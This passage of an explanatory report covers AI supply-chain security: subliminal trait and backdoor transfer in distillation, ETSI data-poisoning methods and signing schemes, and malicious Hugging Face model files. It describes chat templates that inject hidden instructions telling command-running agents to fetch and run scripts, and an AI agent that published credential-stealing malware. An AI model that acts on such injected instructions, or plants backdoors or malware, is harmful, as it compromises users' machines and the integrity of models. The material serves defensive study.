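The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), the team found the links without opening any of them. Child-protection organisations in the United Kingdom and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images. LAION had already calculated hashes for the pictures in its own list in early 2023, in response to the research on address-list poisoning. The team compared the two sets, added hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. Without its own hashes, it would have had to download the pictures again, which is illegal for this material.

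LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That bound applies only to exact copies of images that the organisations already knew about. LAION removed a further 65 million entries, or 176 million in a stricter version, using automatic scores for unsafe content. At least the first version also filtered on suspicious keywords in the text. These filters probably caught some of the images that hash matching missed.

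People who still had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete any pictures no longer listed. The difference between the lists is tens of millions of entries, most of them harmless, so it does not serve as a directory of illegal images. The method requires each picture's original address, so a developer who had merged the pictures into a larger collection and discarded the addresses could not use it.

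LAION could not make anyone do this, because it had published the first version openly and could only appeal to users in general. Applicants for the new version must state their affiliation, which should make them easier to reach next time. LAION also complains that it heard of the finding from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. People who find flaws in ordinary software customarily warn the maintainer first, and a dataset needs a reporting address so that its maintainer can be warned too.

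The trained models were even harder to clean, because a picture's influence is spread over a model's weights and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain without the picture. Thiel therefore proposed that websites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, as Fortune (2023) reported. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, more than eight months after the finding. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

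### Data written by another model

The LAION team could at least search for known images, but some undesirable influences leave nothing recognisable in the data. Developers increasingly train a "student" model on text written by a "teacher" model. Mahari and colleagues found that the creators of about 12% of the datasets they examined had used OpenAI's models for annotation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that has no visible connection with the trait, which they called **subliminal learning**.

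*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a standing instruction saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model.

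Training on any numbers might shift a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares students of a teacher that has a preference, such as for cats, with students of the same model under a neutral instruction. The preference passed to students in all eight new kinds of task the team tried. *Beyond Owls* (2026) applies the same idea to a skill. The researchers trained a teacher to count letters in words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions. A control student trained on the ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6% on letter counting. A student trained on the teacher's answers did better, but still scored far below the teacher's 97.6%. The team also reports that backdoors can pass on in this way, which is more worrying for a buyer than a changed preference.

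Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why it matters that teacher and student share a starting point. In simplified form, suppose the student has weights *θ* and the teacher has *θ* + *Δ*, where *Δ* is a small change that produced the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly *JΔ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *JᵀJΔ*. The overlap between that step and *Δ* is proportional to |*JΔ*|², which is never negative. So imitation on any subject, including number lists, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, if the overlap is zero, brings them no closer. With a different starting point, training on the same numbers need not move the weights in that direction.

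Later experiments mostly support this, with exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* also found no transfer for letter counting. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from Qwen answered "cat" a few percent of the time, up from none in 1,000 answers. A Qwen student did so 57 to 80% of the time. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the two models need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. A strong effect seems to require a shared base model, but it is no longer safe to assume that all transfer does.

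Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It vanished when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power by training a small add-on. It also depended on the wording around the question. A student model preferred wolves in 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, and in 13% when the test used none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the effect without LoRA, in models that had not yet had chat training, so the different set-ups may explain the disagreement. Many organisations fine-tune with LoRA and leave the default instruction in place, and Nief and colleagues did find the effect under those conditions.

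Filtering offers little protection, since the researchers had already removed everything except numbers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, expect standard data audits to miss the signal but see promise in examining how the data would change a model's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that identifies and blocks the transfer in its own test datasets. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that, among simpler measures, training the student on a smaller set of examples, repeated more often, helped most. Rewording the prompts helped slightly, and mixing in trusted data had no overall benefit.

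A buyer who can't see the trait in the data needs to know who or what wrote it. The name of the generating model isn't enough, because the cat-loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with different instructions. The record should also give the model's exact version, any fine-tuning and the instructions it received. If the hospital's annotation contractor uses a language model to draft the annotations, the hospital should know whether that model belongs to the same family as the hospital's own model.

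### What dataset records contain, and who checks them

Several formats could hold this information:

- **Datasheets** are documents in which creators answer questions about why they made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who maintains it. They suit a person reading about one dataset, and become unwieldy for a collection of several hundred.
- **Data Provenance Cards**, which Mahari and colleagues designed for such collections, are files that software can search and combine. They list each dataset's creators, licences and sources, and distinguish human text from machine-generated text.
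- **Hugging Face metadata** sits on the page of each dataset or model. According to *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), it includes the licence and, for a model, the training datasets and the base model.
- **SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX** are standards for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a system. Both have sections for AI and can represent the whole chain from dataset to application.

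Adoption is low where anyone has measured it. Jewitt and colleagues cite earlier counts in which 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declared their training data and about three quarters of the datasets had no recognisable licence label. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) notes that creators may leave the licence entry empty. The two bill-of-materials standards are also harder to adopt because no tool fills them in automatically. Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes a model's data as a whole and does not trace a dataset through its copies.

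Provenance records are more widely adopted than verified. Creators supply the Hugging Face entries themselves, and Jewitt and colleagues know of no tool that can trace licences from there to applications on GitHub. Outside audits such as theirs only compare one statement with another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction fails when a creator leaves out or conceals a source. A digital signature would not solve this, because a creator can sign a false statement.

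The hospital can keep better records of its own letters, because it controls them from the start. For each batch it can store a hash, the date, the annotator, and the version and instructions of any model that helped. If it later learns that one annotator misread an abbreviation, it can find the letters that person annotated, correct them and fine-tune again. It still depends on whatever the developer wrote down about the data behind the model it downloaded.

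## ETSI's work on data supply chains and where it stops

The hospital can record what happens to its own letters, but it also depends on records from everyone who handled data before it. In 2021 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit association that writes technical standards for telecommunications and computing, worked out what such records would have to contain.

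ETSI publishes both reports and standards. A report collects information and may offer advice, but only technical specifications and standards set requirements that an organisation can comply with. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement that an organisation must meet to claim conformance, and "should" marks a recommendation. Conformance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. Trade news sometimes calls a report a standard, as SecurityWorldMarket did in *ETSI launches data quality metrics framework standard*.

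### From a report to a standard

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) is Group Report SAI 002. It gives the views of the members who took part in one industry group, not those of ETSI as a whole. ETSI published a new version in January 2025 as Technical Report 104 048.

The two versions appear to differ little. The 2025 abstract adds a first sentence that introduces the subject as the security problems of data supply chains, then repeats the 2021 statement of scope almost word for word. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) came out in the same month and also has a predecessor from the industry group, so ETSI was probably republishing the group's older reports under new numbers. The body of the report may contain revisions, but the abstract mentions no new finding or method.

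In April 2025, an ETSI technical committee completed Technical Specification 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), which covers the security of AI systems in general. According to ETSI's announcement (2025), it contains 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones. ETSI then put the text through its European Standard procedure, which combines a public enquiry with a vote. ETSI adopted the result, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

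ETSI had already used the same wording for the supply-chain and documentation provisions in its April specification. That specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including American guidance on software bills of materials, but the European Standard lists the same 21 as background that an organisation does not have to follow.

Neither document cites the two reports on data supply chains. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to guidelines from British and American cyber security agencies and to a British government code of practice. The standard therefore has a different origin from the 2021 report, which helps explain why it omits much of what the report recommends. ETSI handles related subjects separately. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) covers AI models,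 and Cadzow (2025), in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, lists a specification for the computing platforms that run them among ETSI's active projects.

### Where an attacker can change the data

ETSI follows training data through acquisition, curation, training and testing, and deployment. In acquisition, an organisation collects data from sensors, files, websites or other models. Curation includes storing, cleaning, converting and labelling it. ETSI considers curation the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, deliberate or accidental, because the people who do it need to edit the raw data. It is particularly concerned about subcontractors that handle data for several companies.

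During training, the developer holds back part of the data to test the model. ETSI wants this part protected in the same way as the rest. An attacker who could alter both parts might make the test count a planted mistake as correct. After deployment, the operator monitors the model and often retrains it on new data, so the cycle starts again. The data can change each time it passes from one organisation to another.

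The report distinguishes three methods of attack, which need different kinds of access:

- **Label modification** changes the labels and leaves the data alone. One of the hospital contractor's annotators could mark a wrong dose as correct.
- **Data injection** adds new records, such as invented letters slipped into a batch. According to ETSI, acquisition is particularly vulnerable to it.
- **Data modification** alters existing records, for instance the doses in real letters. The attacker needs full access to the data, and the risk is highest during curation.

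ETSI also mentions research, then very recent, in which attackers degraded a model just by changing the order of its training data. Every record in such an attack is genuine, so checking the records one by one would not reveal the attack.

In 2021 ETSI knew of no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had caused substantial harm. It warned that this was weak evidence of safety, because a competent, targeted attack is hard to detect. Its examples come from experiments and from systems that accepted data directly from the public. In one incident, users of a social media chatbot coordinated to feed it offensive messages, and its owner soon withdrew it. In the example closest to the hospital, an experiment used records that set doses of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. A relatively small number of malicious records caused a large change in the dose for more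 than half of the patients.

### One signature for a billion records

ETSI's main technical proposal combines the hashes and digital signatures described earlier. The supplier hashes the data, signs the hashes, and sends the buyer the data, hashes and signature. The buyer checks the signature, then hashes the received data and compares the new hashes with the signed ones. The buyer also has to confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier, either directly or through a third party that both trust.

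The list of hashes becomes unwieldy for a large dataset. For 2³⁰ records (about 1.07 billion) with 32-byte hashes, the list takes up 34 gigabytes. If the supplier signs the whole list at once, a buyer needs all 34 gigabytes to check a single record. ETSI recommends a **hash tree** to avoid this.

To build the tree, the supplier hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2²⁹ hashes. Each further round halves the number, and after 30 rounds of pairing one hash remains, the root. Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root, so the supplier needs to sign only the root.

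To prove that a record *x* belongs to the dataset, the supplier sends it with the 30 hashes that it meets on the way up, *s*₁ to *s*₃₀. Writing *H* for the hash function, the buyer calculates

*h*₀ = *H*(*x*), *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀, *s*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *s*₂), …, *h*₃₀ = *H*(*h*₂₉, *s*₃₀),

keeping the two hashes of each pair in their original order. If *h*₃₀ equals the signed root, the record was in the dataset when the supplier built the tree. The proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

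A tree also makes changes easier to find. When two copies of a dataset have different roots, their owners can compare the hashes one level down, follow the branch that differs, and reach an altered record after 30 levels. ETSI lets the designer choose the number of branches at each level. With 1,024 branches instead of two, the same dataset needs three levels. The hashes above the bottom row then take up about 34 megabytes instead of 34 gigabytes, but each proof grows to 98 kilobytes. The hospital might prefer a tree that follows its filing system, with a branch for each annotator, so that a mismatch leads to one person's work.

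ETSI defines integrity as assurance of "accuracy and completeness", which a hash can't fully establish, even as part of a hash tree. If the hospital hashes its letters before sending them to the contractor, it can detect altered text (data modification) and extra letters (data injection) when they come back. It can't use those hashes to detect wrong labels, because the labels did not exist when it made the hashes. The contractor could sign the finished labels, but the signature would cover any wrong ones too.

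### Why checking the whole chain means training again

To protect the whole chain, ETSI would have the developer hash and sign more than the data. Its list also includes the exact preprocessing steps, the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, the initial and final weights, the test results, and the random seeds, which are the starting values for a program's random choices. Training programs usually shuffle their data, so a buyer needs the seeds to reproduce the order.

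Even if every signature is valid, the buyer knows only that the data and weights are the ones the developer signed. The developer could have signed a clean dataset along with weights trained on a different one. To rule this out, the buyer would have to repeat the preprocessing and training and see whether they produce the same weights. ETSI acknowledges that verifying the complete chain "essentially amounts to performing the whole machine learning process again", perhaps with some shortcuts.

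A buyer with the resources to do that would have little need for the supplier. Even without tampering, repeating the training may give slightly different weights, so the buyer would also have to accept an approximate match, which gives an attacker some room to alter the weights undetected.

ETSI therefore suggests a partial check. If the developer saves the weights after each training step, the buyer can load one saved copy, repeat the next step on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Storage is a problem, since 10,000 copies of a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each would take up 140 terabytes.

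Suppose an attacker altered 10 of 10,000 training steps and the buyer repeats 100 steps chosen at random. The buyer has a 99% chance of missing any particular altered step. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, so the check detects the attack only about 10% of the time. The table shows the results for larger samples and for an attacker who altered a single step.

| Steps repeated, out of 10,000 | Chance of detection if 10 were altered | Chance of detection if 1 was altered |
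|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 670 | 50% | 7% |
| 2,590 | 95% | 26% |
| 9,500 | almost 100% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of detecting tampering, the buyer has to repeat about a quarter of the training run if ten steps were altered, and nearly all of it if only one was. ETSI warns that a strong attacker can get past a partial check with high probability and suggests complete verification for high-risk uses.

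A buyer could probably improve on these figures by also looking for unusual jumps between saved copies, which doesn't require repeating any training. An attacker who alters only one step has to make a large change, which this check could catch. Spreading the change over hundreds of steps would avoid a jump, but the random sample would then be much more likely to include an altered step.

However, repeating the training, whether in part or in full, does not detect poison that was already in the data when the developer signed it. Each step would give the expected result, and the buyer would end up with the same poisoned model.

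### Looking for poison in the data itself

For data that was bad from the start, ETSI describes methods that examine the content. It cites Microsoft guidance that organisations should assume both the data and its provider are compromised. **Outlier sanitisation** trains a model to exclude records that differ sharply from trusted ones. **Reject on negative impact** excludes records that noticeably lower the model's accuracy. A third method groups the data by source and discards sources whose data looks anomalous. This method requires provenance records, which many datasets lack.

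ETSI notes that an attacker can defeat an outlier filter by gradually shifting what it accepts as normal. ETSI does not discuss a different weakness in filters that reject records for lowering accuracy. A backdoor may leave accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, so such a filter would probably miss the records that planted it.

The case for filtering also depends on ETSI's claim that poison has limited impact unless it lies "outside of typical expected inputs", for which ETSI cites two reviews of the field from 2016 and 2018. Research on "clean-label" poisoning counts against this claim. In a clean-label attack, each poisoned example has the label a careful person would give it, and the attacker changes its content only slightly. Subliminal learning is also evidence against the claim, since lists of ordinary numbers were enough to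 pass on a preference. ETSI may still be right in a weaker sense, because poison that looks normal to a person might look unusual in the model's internal calculations. A filter would then have to examine those calculations as well as the records.

ETSI also considers **federated learning**, in which several data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital in a group, for example, would train the model on its own letters and send only the resulting changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. A single attacker then controls a smaller share of the data. But the other hospitals can't inspect the attacker's letters, and ETSI concludes that supply-chain risks become much harder to assess. A small share is less reassuring if a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples regardless of the size of the dataset, as it did in experiments with language models.

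### The missing framework and ETSI's five principles

ETSI found in 2021 that no legal, policy or standards framework specifically covered the security of data supply chains. It had reviewed data protection law in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Japan, Australia and China, along with work on AI by international standards bodies. Most of the laws cover the privacy of personal data and barely address tampering. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security, but organisations have to decide how to achieve it and make sure their suppliers comply.

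Privacy law could itself create a small risk. ETSI suggests that if many people exercised their right to have their data erased, a model trained on that data might no longer be valid, and an attacker could try to cause this.

ETSI's finding is now out of date on guidance. In May 2025 the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, and several partner agencies published advice on AI data security that treats the data supply chain as one of three main areas of risk. The measures it covers include digital signatures and provenance tracking. Like ETSI's report, it does not set requirements.

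ETSI did not regard the missing framework as necessarily bad, because ordinary security practice already deals with many of the threats. Attackers often reach training data through stolen passwords or badly protected storage, as they would any other data. But it saw value in guidance written for AI data, and suggested five principles for it:

- Check hashes, and decide how thoroughly according to the risk.
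- Fine-tune or regularly retrain models on data that the organisation has verified itself or has other reasons to trust.
- Follow standard security practice, including "least privilege", which means giving people and programs only the access they need.
- Keep logs at every stage of processing and deployment.
- Assess data and models as one would any other component from a supplier.

ETSI deliberately left specific techniques off this list because, it explained, they were still in development and changing quickly, and many required considerable practical knowledge of AI. These are good reasons for leaving out filters. A standard that required outlier filtering in 2021 would have committed its users to a disputed assumption about what poisoned data looks like. These reasons hardly apply to hash trees, which cryptographers have used for decades and which require no knowledge of AI.

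The advice on retraining also calls for some caution. Later training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors described earlier, but others survived. ETSI itself notes that frequent retraining limits the effect of any one poisoned dataset but gives attackers more data to target.

The report deals mainly with data and treats models as part of the chain only because they can generate data for further training. It excludes data theft, which ETSI considers a traditional security problem. A buyer who followed the report would still need other guidance on the model file, the software and the hardware.

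### What the European Standard requires

In EN 304 223, ETSI (2025) assigns duties to roles, and one organisation can have several roles. The hospital is a "Developer" because it adapts a model, a "System Operator" because it runs one, and a "Data Custodian" because it controls the letters. The table lists the provisions that matter most for a supply chain.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
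|---|---|---|
| Outside components and providers | Assess the risks and carry out due diligence | Make sure the provider follows the standard |
| Poorly documented or poorly secured components | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls | |
| Released models | Repeat the evaluations before use | |
| Data and inputs | Apply checks and sanitisation, depending on access | |
| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the source, such as the page's web address, and the date and time |
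| Design records | Keep a clear audit trail | Pass the documentation downstream and include the sources of training data |
| Model components supplied to others | Release cryptographic hashes | |

Every provision in the clause headed "Secure the supply chain" is mandatory ("shall"). For example, an operator who picks a component that is "not well-documented or secured" "shall be able to justify" the decision. That can be easy to do, because ETSI's own example of a justification is that there was no other supplier. The duty to repeat evaluations is more useful because the hospital would have to test the downloaded model itself instead of relying on the developer's published scores, although such tests can miss a backdoor.

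The standard is much weaker on datasets than on models. Under the documentation clause, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components", but no provision requires a hash or signature for a dataset. Organisations must "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" their assets, which presumably include datasets, but they can choose how. The standard omits ETSI's 2021 proposal to sign the data at each stage, and it provides no way to check that a model was trained on the data its developer names.

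ETSI requires developers to record the origin of public data, but only recommends recording the exact page and the time of collection. A developer could arguably meet the requirement by naming a large web crawl. ETSI explains that the more detailed record would let developers find out whether their data included material from a reported poisoning attack. The time of collection matters because the content at an address can change, for example when a domain expires. ETSI has no equivalent requirement to record the origin of data from a private seller or an annotation contractor. However, its recommendation to list training sources covers fine-tuning data, and its general requirement to keep an audit trail covers datasets.

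Even good records may not reach the buyer, because the standard only recommends that developers pass them on. Organisations also have to check only the data they can access. The hospital can examine its own letters, but not the web pages used to train the model it downloaded. The standard doesn't specify how to do the checks or how thorough they must be.

Two cross-references in the standard also point to clauses that lack the material they are cited for. The provision on protecting training data cites the supply-chain clause "for details on securing data", but that clause contains none. It lists Data Custodians among those it primarily applies to but gives them no duty. The provision on checking data cites the infrastructure clause for rules on open source, but that clause does not mention open source. The April specification has the same two references, so the public enquiry and vote did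 not correct them.

The requirements for reporting problems have a similar gap. Developers and System Operators must publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but Data Custodians do not have to. An organisation that only maintains a dataset could conform without providing a contact address, although LAION's experience showed why one is needed.

Other ETSI documents may help with parts of this. A guide gives examples of how to meet the provisions of the April specification, and a separate specification covers how to assess conformance to the European Standard. The report on data quality defines 18 metrics and mathematical methods for measuring them, according to SecurityWorldMarket. These metrics could reveal missing or unrepresentative data, but they seem less suited to finding deliberate poisoning, since 90 altered letters among 5,000 would barely change an average.

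The hospital can fill some of the gaps through its contract with the annotation company. It could require a signed root hash for each batch of letters, a record of who annotated each letter, and an address for reporting errors. It has no such contract with the developer of its open-weight model. Under the standard's binding provisions on integrity, the hospital can expect at most a hash of the model's components from that developer, and only if the developer has chosen to follow the standard.

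## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

The hospital downloaded its open-weight model from a hub. Opening the model can be dangerous even if it matches the developer's published hash, because with some file formats, opening a model also runs any program an attacker has put inside it. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can publish a model repository, which is a folder of files with a record of every version. The site hosted about 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026.

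### How opening a model can run a program

Many model files use **pickle**, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. A step can call almost any function available to Python, including one that runs commands on the computer. An attacker who adds a step that downloads malware can therefore infect a machine before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, a popular library for training and running models, uses pickle for its own files. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran an attacker's commands this way.

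In *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, the pseudonymous researcher halaali198 (2026) reported a case from March 2026 in which a repository presented as a Qwen2 language model held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. A file that size can hold about 5,000 weights at two bytes each, while even a small language model has hundreds of millions. Loading the file gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

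Some repositories also include their own loading code, because a new kind of model may need functions that the standard libraries lack. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code if the user enables `trust_remote_code`. The repository's author can then run any program on the user's machine, whatever format the weights are in.

The security company JFrog found such an attack in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had published a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to code that stole passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

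People who run models on their own computers often download them as **GGUF** files. Each file holds everything needed to run the model, including its weights and a **chat template**. The weights are usually stored at lower precision, which can make a model 50 to 75% smaller, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The chat template is a small program that turns the conversation and any standing instructions into the text the model reads.

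*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that the software running the model applies this template before every reply. The usual C++ programs for GGUF files run the template in a restricted environment where it can't reach the operating system, but it can still add text to the conversation that never appears in the chat window. To infect the computer, the attacker then needs a person, or an AI agent with permission to run commands, to act on that text.

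The hospital's assistant can't run commands, but a hidden line in its template could make the model halve the dose of one medicine in its letters, much as a backdoor in the weights could. The line would be far easier to find than the backdoor because a template is readable text. Pillar Security (2025) warned that a Hugging Face page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one, so the hospital should read the template in the file it downloaded.

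### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a format designed to avoid the dangers of pickle. A safetensors file holds blocks of numbers and a table that gives the name, shape and position of each block. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. As Düzgün notes, it also rejects a file unless the listed blocks fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

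| Where an attacker could work | What the attacker gains | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a pickle file | A program that runs on loading | Yes |
| Space after the weights | A place to store a program, which something else must start | Yes |
| Loading code in the repository | A program that runs if the user allows it | No |
| Chat template | Hidden text in the conversation | No, because the template is in a separate file |
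| The weights themselves | A backdoor | No |

A repository can offer the same model in both formats, so a user has to check that the program loads the safetensors version. Safetensors is still a large improvement because it removes the only attack route on this list that needs no further action from the user after loading.

### The false copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. The model finds and removes personal details in text, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo* (2026). The hospital might well want to use it to remove patients' names from letters before the letters go to the annotation contractor.

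On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found a malicious copy on Hugging Face, under the account Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Their main change was to the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script from it.

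The script began by printing fake training results to look like an ordinary loading program. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. The attackers gave the function that did this a name suggesting that it verified the files. On Windows, the command led to malware that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, it failed without an error message. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could replace the malware without changing anything on Hugging Face. A scan of the repository could find only the script that fetched the command.

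The copy became the top trending repository on the hub. Its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer considers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The published evidence is about the likes, 657 of which came from accounts with names in one of two formats that a program could easily generate, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Attackers who faked the likes probably faked many of the downloads too, so the download count can't be used to estimate how many people ran the script.

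Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. On 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script. Most were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it, and to change every password that had been stored on it.

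A user who accepted only safetensors files could still have lost every password, because the attack depended on the script, not the model file. Choosing a popular repository would not have protected users either. The most useful check would have been to follow the link from OpenAI's website to the genuine repository, or to verify a signature if OpenAI had supplied one.

### Five GGUF repositories with hidden instructions

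On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious GGUF files. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The next day, Düzgün reported five malicious repositories, which belonged to two accounts and had 2,428 downloads in total.

The account Mir2k had published two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained a trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of a computer) after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files reads only the parts listed at the start of the file, so both models worked normally. The attacker had also compressed the trojan in one of them, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

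Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced these on 26 November with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and use the machine to mine cryptocurrency. People who downloaded the models before 26 November had the trojan on their disks, but nothing in the model prompted them to start it.

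The account timdedid used a different method in the other three repositories, which contained no trojan. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

The title of Düzgün's report describes the downloads as "2400+ Victims", although the text explains that downloads are not people. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the number of infected computers is unknown. It may be much smaller than the number of downloads, since infection also required a person, or an agent with broad permissions, to run a strange command.

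Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the downloads had reached 2,807 by then. KIberblick found that Ollama, another site that distributes models, was still offering one of the timdedid files that day. Its hash matched the one Düzgün had published, and the page showed 173 downloads. Copies of the image dataset LAION-5B also remained in circulation after the original was withdrawn.

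Pillar Security had described the method to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models, in June 2025, well before this. Pillar says their replies left users responsible for vetting models and did not treat the problem as a flaw in the platforms. Hugging Face was in a much better position than its users to check templates, even though users choose what they run and a hub can't judge the purpose of every instruction in a template. The hub holds all the templates, whereas each user sees only a few, and a scan by one outside researcher was enough to find these five.

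### How developers use models that a scanner has flagged

A warning on Hugging Face protects people only if they see it and act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) of Adelaide University tested whether developers do, using the 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January 2026. The flags cover files that could run code when loaded, unsafe operations that run when the model is used, and suspicious structures in the model's design.

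The researchers searched GitHub for the exact names of these models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. Hugging Face's records listed 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, and 1,239 applications hosted on the hub whose code named at least one flagged model.

One flagged sentiment classification model had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which used safetensors. The rest kept the older format, which shows that an unsafe format can spread through fine-tuning even when no one intends harm.

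A program can name a model without loading it, so the team looked more closely at 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They converted each program into a graph of its operations and searched for recurring paths from a flagged model's name to the function that downloads or loads it. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns, none of which included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Some programs did test a condition before loading, but for other reasons, such as to see whether a copy was already on the disk.

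This method finds common habits and could miss a careful project that does something unusual. A company might also check models when it copies them to an internal store, which would not show up in the code that later loads them. The result is good evidence that open-source developers rarely check models when they load them, but weaker evidence about hospitals or banks with their own procedures.

The team also identified 553 places where code appeared to load a flagged model using a method that could trigger the flagged problem. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe pickle files. In 261, the function had a safeguard, but the developer had omitted it or turned it off. The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, because PyTorch has restricted pickle loading by default since version 2.6, released in 2025. Code that omits the setting may therefore be unsafe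 only on older installations.

### Why one count is 16,977 and the other is five

The two figures come from searches for different things, so one could suggest that Hugging Face is full of malware and the other that it has almost none.

| | Protect AI's database | Düzgün's scan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Unsafe formats, operations and structures | Malicious templates and programs hidden in GGUF files |
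| Coverage | 1.4 million repositories by April 2025 | 3.27 million repositories on 26 November 2026 |
| Meaning of a result | The model could run harmful code or behave unsafely | Somebody planted an attack |
| Result | 16,977 models by January 2026 | 5 repositories |

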